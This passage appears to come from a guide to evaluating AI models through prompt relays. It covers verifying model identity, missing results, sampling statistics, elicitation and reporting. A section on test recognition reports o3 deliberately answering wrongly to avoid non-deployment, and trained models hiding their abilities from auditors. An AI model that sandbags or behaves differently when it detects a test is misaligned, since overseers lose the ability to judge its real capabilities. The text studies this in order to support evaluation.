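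The encryption slows the computing by less than 5%, and the human steps take much longer. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes in the 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute, with everyone on one call. Transferring the files and running the model took 71 seconds of that time. The participants had no real secrets to negotiate over.

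The pilot's protection had gaps. An enclave is meant to protect users from the company that owns the computer, but in the pilot Google owned both the computer and the model. Google's services also signed and verified the report identifying the software that was running, and AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code. Physical attacks are another problem. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes one that takes three minutes and defeats the protections of all three major chipmakers. The attacker must fit a small device beneath a memory chip and take control of the operating system, which is hard for a stranger but much easier for the data centre's owner.

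The pilot therefore protects well against accidental leaks, which are probably the more common problem, but less well against a developer determined to cheat on its own machines. A neutral host, such as Microsoft's cloud in the 2024 trial, would help. But a developer that used one for its best model would have to worry about physical attacks on its weights.

Another obstacle is that the largest models need many processors working together, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to such models. The pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, on a single graphics processor. The timing of messages between processors could also reveal something about the model's design.

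Hiding the prompts also prevents the developer from screening them for misuse, such as requests for help making a nerve agent or a long series of prompts meant to copy the model. The two sides could agree on a filter that runs inside the enclave and blocks dangerous outputs, or they could have the software return only totals instead of individual answers. Without such a safeguard, the developer should accept hidden prompts only from testers it would trust with any answer the model might give.

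## Checking the answers and deciding what they show

The linguist's file should produce 5,000 outputs, and the operator reports that the model named the right person in 70% of them. Before the linguist publishes that figure, she needs some reason to think the outputs came from the model she asked for.

### Did the named model answer?

An operator can run the wrong model by accident, or a cheaper one to save money. Third-party operators deserve the most suspicion. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Of the 24 models they tested from three of the services, 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% of a set of medical questions right through Google's own interface, but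 only about 37% through the resellers. The drop alone doesn't prove that the resellers ran another model, since a badly configured service might score as low. Either way, a paper that reported 37% as Gemini's score would be wrong.

Asking the model for its name is a weak check because the operator controls the system prompt. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) instructed three other companies' models to present themselves as Meta's Llama, and the models' answers about their identity became much less reliable.

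A statistical comparison of the outputs works better. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe one that needs only text:

1. The tester sends about 25 prompts to the service and collects about ten samples for each.
2. She does the same with a copy of the model that she trusts, at the same settings.
3. For each prompt, software takes two outputs at a time and counts the positions at which both have the same character. It averages the counts for pairs from the service, pairs from the trusted copy, and mixed pairs.
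4. It adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third.
5. It shuffles the outputs between the two sets at random, repeats the calculation, and does this a thousand times.

Suppose pairs from the same source match at 30 positions on average and mixed pairs at 22. The result is 30 + 30 − 2 × 22 = 16. If both sources ran the same model at the same settings, mixed pairs would match about as often as same-source pairs, and the result would be close to zero. If only 3 of the 1,000 shuffles give 16 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

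In trials with known models, the test nearly always detected when one model had replaced another, but it detected swaps between closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial versions of Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each check cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't prove a swap, because the provider may have compressed the model to save memory or added a watermark.

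Cai and colleagues found several ways to defeat such tests. When a compressed version supplied a fifth of the answers, the test did no better than chance. A dishonest operator can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Honest operators can appear dishonest too. At temperature zero, the outputs of several commercial services never exactly matched those of a local copy of the same model on 100 prompts, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

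A newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026), is better at catching partial swaps. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, corrects for anything that shifts all the answers together, such as a different temperature, and counts the answers that are still far too surprising. When a tenth of 200 answers came from a substitute, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 7% of the time. In one of the other trials, it never detected an earlier version of the claimed model, which is the kind of substitution a developer is likely to make if it mixes up its own models.

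The linguist can't use either method normally, because both need a trusted copy of the model or its weights, which only the developer has. She can still check for consistency by adding the same 25 open-ended prompts to every batch and using Gao and colleagues' test to check whether the model or its settings changed between batches. Each prompt should ask for a paragraph, since one-word answers like "David" give her little to compare. After the public release, she can run the same prompts through her own account and compare again. This might have exposed the difference between the two versions of Llama 4 even if Meta had given them the same name.

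### Did the developer report every result?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026), which is about 234 problems, or 6% of the 4,000.

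One correct proof is enough to show that the model can solve open problems, and 42% of the results came with a complete proof that a computer can check. A mathematician who is thinking of giving the model her own problem also needs to know how many problems OpenAI tried. It tried 4,000 and got 234 full solutions, a success rate of 6%. The published papers would look the same if it had tried 400 problems, a rate of 59%, or 40,000, a rate of 0.6%. The 6% applies to her problem only if it resembles the ones OpenAI chose.

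When a company doesn't publish how many problems it tried, people guess. After OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, repeated a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them. That would be a success rate of 2%, but the rumour is poor evidence for the figure.

Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained the day after the October release that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate or the procedure. He was too harsh about the failure rate, since readers can roughly estimate it from the total of 4,000, though not which kinds of problem the model failed on. His complaint about the procedure is more convincing. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI did say most results came from a single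 prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI put the average computing at about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. But it published the prompts for only ten results. It also said that one of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, had not come from its standard procedure, so readers can infer little from the three-hour average about how much computing that result took.

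Results may also depend on one another. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. Leech and colleagues count 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics. Anyone who measures ability by the number of papers should count papers that rest on the same argument as one.

A developer that publishes an answer to every question may still have picked the best of several attempts. In February 2026 OpenAI released attempts at all ten First Proof problems, but its staff had chosen some of them this way. The model was also still in training. An early version solved two of the problems, and later ones solved at least three more, by OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI acknowledged that its process was "not as clean as we would like". Its total of five therefore shows what a team could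 get from a series of versions in a week, which is probably more than any one version would have solved in a single attempt.

The linguist can guard against missing answers by numbering her requests from 1 to 5,000 and asking the operator to account for each number. Suppose she receives 4,700 answers, of which 3,290 are right. The model scored 70% on the answers she received. If the 300 missing answers were all wrong, the true score would be 66%, and if they were all right, it would be 72%. She can publish that range without knowing what happened to the missing answers. If 2,000 were missing, the range would be too wide to be of much use.

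### How many samples did each success take?

Suppose a model gets a question right 20% of the time. If the operator draws ten independent samples, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The chance that all ten are right is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

| Success rate per sample | At least one right in ten | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Practically zero |
| 20% | 89% | Practically zero |
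| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | Practically 100% | 11% |
| 95% | Practically 100% | 60% |
| 99% | Practically 100% | 90% |

As with the DALL-E 2 pictures, the right measure depends on how the model will be used. A mathematician with a proof checker needs the measure in the middle column, and a hospital that uses the model to read prescriptions needs the one in the last column. If a report says only that the model "can" do something, readers also need to know the number of attempts.

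Ten samples give only a rough idea of the success rate. In the linguist's first test, the model answered David in seven of ten outputs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 93%, so the model might usually fail on this story or almost always succeed.

The batch is more precise, but less so than its size suggests. Each template has 250 outputs, made up of five samples for each of 50 stories. If the model finds some stories much easier than others, five answers to one story tell her less than answers to five different stories. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of outputs by

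1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of samples per story and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same story. It is 0 if the choice of story makes no difference and 1 if all five answers always agree. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 250 outputs are worth about 83 independent ones. For a template with a score of 70%, the margin of error is then about 10 points either way instead of 6.

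### What does a failure show?

If a model fails every time in n independent trials, its true success rate may still be above zero. The highest rate that is compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At this rate, a run of n failures would happen 5% of the time.

| Trials, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
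| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 trials, 3/n gives nearly the same answer. The formula also applies to a set of prompts. None of the fourteen DALL-E 2 captions produced ten correct images, but if they had been a random sample of difficult captions, up to 19% of all such captions might have done so.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how much harm a success would do and how many times somebody can try. An attacker who wants a program that breaks into a server can automatically test each one the model writes. At a success rate of 1%, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one that works. Three hundred failures therefore don't show that a model is safe against such an attacker, though they are good evidence that an ordinary user won't get a working program by asking once.

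These limits hold only for the prompts and settings in the test, and another wording might succeed at once.

### Did the model get its best chance?

Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do. A tester might show the model a few solved examples, let it reason for longer, give it a calculator or a place to keep notes, or have it check its own answer. An outsider who sends prompts by email may have two or three rounds to learn what works, while the model's developers have months.

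The set-up can matter a great deal even for the strongest models. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The second score shows that the model could pass the whole test, but someone who had seen only the first might have concluded that almost a third of it was too hard for the model.

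The lower score from the standard set-up is still valid, because that set-up lets people compare models on equal terms and is probably closer to what a customer gets without special preparation. If a developer adapts the set-up for its own model but tests a competitor's model on the standard one, the comparison is unfair. The best practice is to publish both scores and describe the changes.

How much elicitation a test needs depends on the claim. If the linguist wants to say how often users will get a wrong answer, she should word her questions as users would. If she wants to say that the model can't follow more than eight handovers, she should first let it reason for longer, show it a solved example, and tell it to write down who holds the key after each step. She can try these on practice stories and keep the scored stories for the final run. A tester who wants to rule out a dangerous ability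 should try at least as hard to elicit it as a determined criminal would, which is rarely possible through a relay.

### When the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may also do worse than it could on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research described an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model came across a document saying that models would not be deployed if they did too well at chemistry. In some runs, the model's written reasoning showed that it then gave wrong answers deliberately. The researchers designed the experiment to provoke this behaviour, so the result shows that sandbagging is possible but not that it is common.

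Outsiders may have trouble telling when a model is hiding its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners describe a contest in which one team trained some of five models to hide their abilities and another team tried to identify them. Those models imitated weaker ones well enough that methods using only prompts and outputs failed to identify them. Further training on correct solutions revealed the hidden abilities, but outsiders can't do that by sending prompts. A model that hid its abilities without being deliberately trained to might do it less well.

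The evidence from 2026 is more about models recognising tests than about sandbagging. When GPT-6 Astra kept writing that it might be in a test, Apollo worried that the model had behaved better than usual. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities would instead have a reason to do worse, because a low score might make people more willing to release it.

The linguist can look for signs of this by presenting the same stories both as quiz questions and as ordinary messages from somebody who needs the key and wants to know whom to call. If the model does much better on the messages, it may have recognized the quiz as a test, though the difference in wording could also explain the gap. If she can get the model's written reasoning, she can also search it for remarks about tests. Finding none wouldn't prove much, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. For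 stories about keys, a bad prompt or a missing ability is a far more likely explanation of failure than sandbagging, but testers should take sandbagging seriously when they test whether a model can help make a virus.

### Questions that outputs can't answer

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published research and interviewed researchers to find out what access each kind of work needs. Prompt submission covers most of sampling, one of their five categories, but very little of the other four.

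| Access | A question that needs it | Can a prompt scheme provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | How often does the model name the right person? | Yes. The operator can also report word probabilities if the developer agrees. |
| Fine-tuning | Would a little more training make it succeed? | No |
| Inspecting the internals | Where in the model is the information about who has the key? | No |
| Modifying the internals | Does changing that information change the answer? | No |
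| Background information and related models | Were similar stories in the training data? Do larger versions do better? | Only if the developer answers questions or runs the other versions too |

The third and fourth questions matter because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. The linguist's waving sentence rules out one shortcut, repeating the last name, but there may be others. She could ask the model how it reached its answer, but *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model handles such a request like any other prompt. Its explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

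Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than send prompts and read the outputs. Black-box testers find failures largely by trial and error, while testers who can see the model's internals can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause one. Testers with fuller access can also train the model further to bring out dormant abilities. Black-box testers can't examine the parts of a system separately, so they may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a removable filter. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents about how the developer built and tested the model. To address worries about leaks, they suggest that auditors could work through a secure interface or at the developer's offices, without taking the weights away.

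A slow relay also discourages casual experimentation. In informal notes on GPT-3, the AI researcher David Krueger suggested that people with full access to a model, more than those using a programming interface, play with it on a whim and discover things they weren't looking for. A programming interface answers in seconds, so someone who has to fill in a form and wait two days for each reply will play even less.

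There is still a good case for black-box work. Bucknall and Trager found that basic sampling was enough for many of the evaluations being done at the time, though the researchers they interviewed doubted that this would remain true. A single output can prove that a model is able to do something, or disprove a developer's claim that it never does. Repeated sampling can show how often users will meet a failure, even if nobody knows its cause. Testers can do all of this without understanding the model's internals.

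Casper and colleagues are right about the claim that a model is safe, which is the one developers would most like to make. That claim relies on testers having found nothing bad, which is only as strong as evidence as their search was thorough. An outsider who has sent 300 prompts can honestly report that she found no dangerous answers, but a developer that quotes her as evidence that there are none is claiming more than she showed.

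### A reporting checklist

The right-hand column gives entries the linguist might publish with her results.

| What to report | The linguist's entry |
|---|---|
| The model, the operator and the dates | The version number from the log, the developer's staff as operator, and the day of the run |
| How she checked which model answered | 25 open-ended prompts in each batch, which she will repeat after the public release |
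| The prompts and settings | All 20 templates and 50 rows, the system prompt, temperature, effort setting, length limit and tools |
| Prompts she wrote but didn't use | Three templates that she dropped because people disagreed about the answer |
| Samples and stopping rule | Five for each filled prompt, fixed before the run |
| Scoring rule | The name on the last line, with a fingerprint of the file posted beforehand |
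| Missing outputs | 300 of 5,000, with the operator's reason for each |
| Score and uncertainty | 70% of the outputs received, or 66% to 72% of all 5,000, with a margin of error for each template |
| Attempts to get better answers | Two wordings, one solved example and two effort settings, with the score for each |
| Signs that the model recognised a test | The scores for the quiz and message versions, and any remarks about tests in the reasoning |
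| Money and control | Who paid, who could ask for changes before publication, and what they removed |
| What the test can't show | Why the model fails, and whether further training would help |
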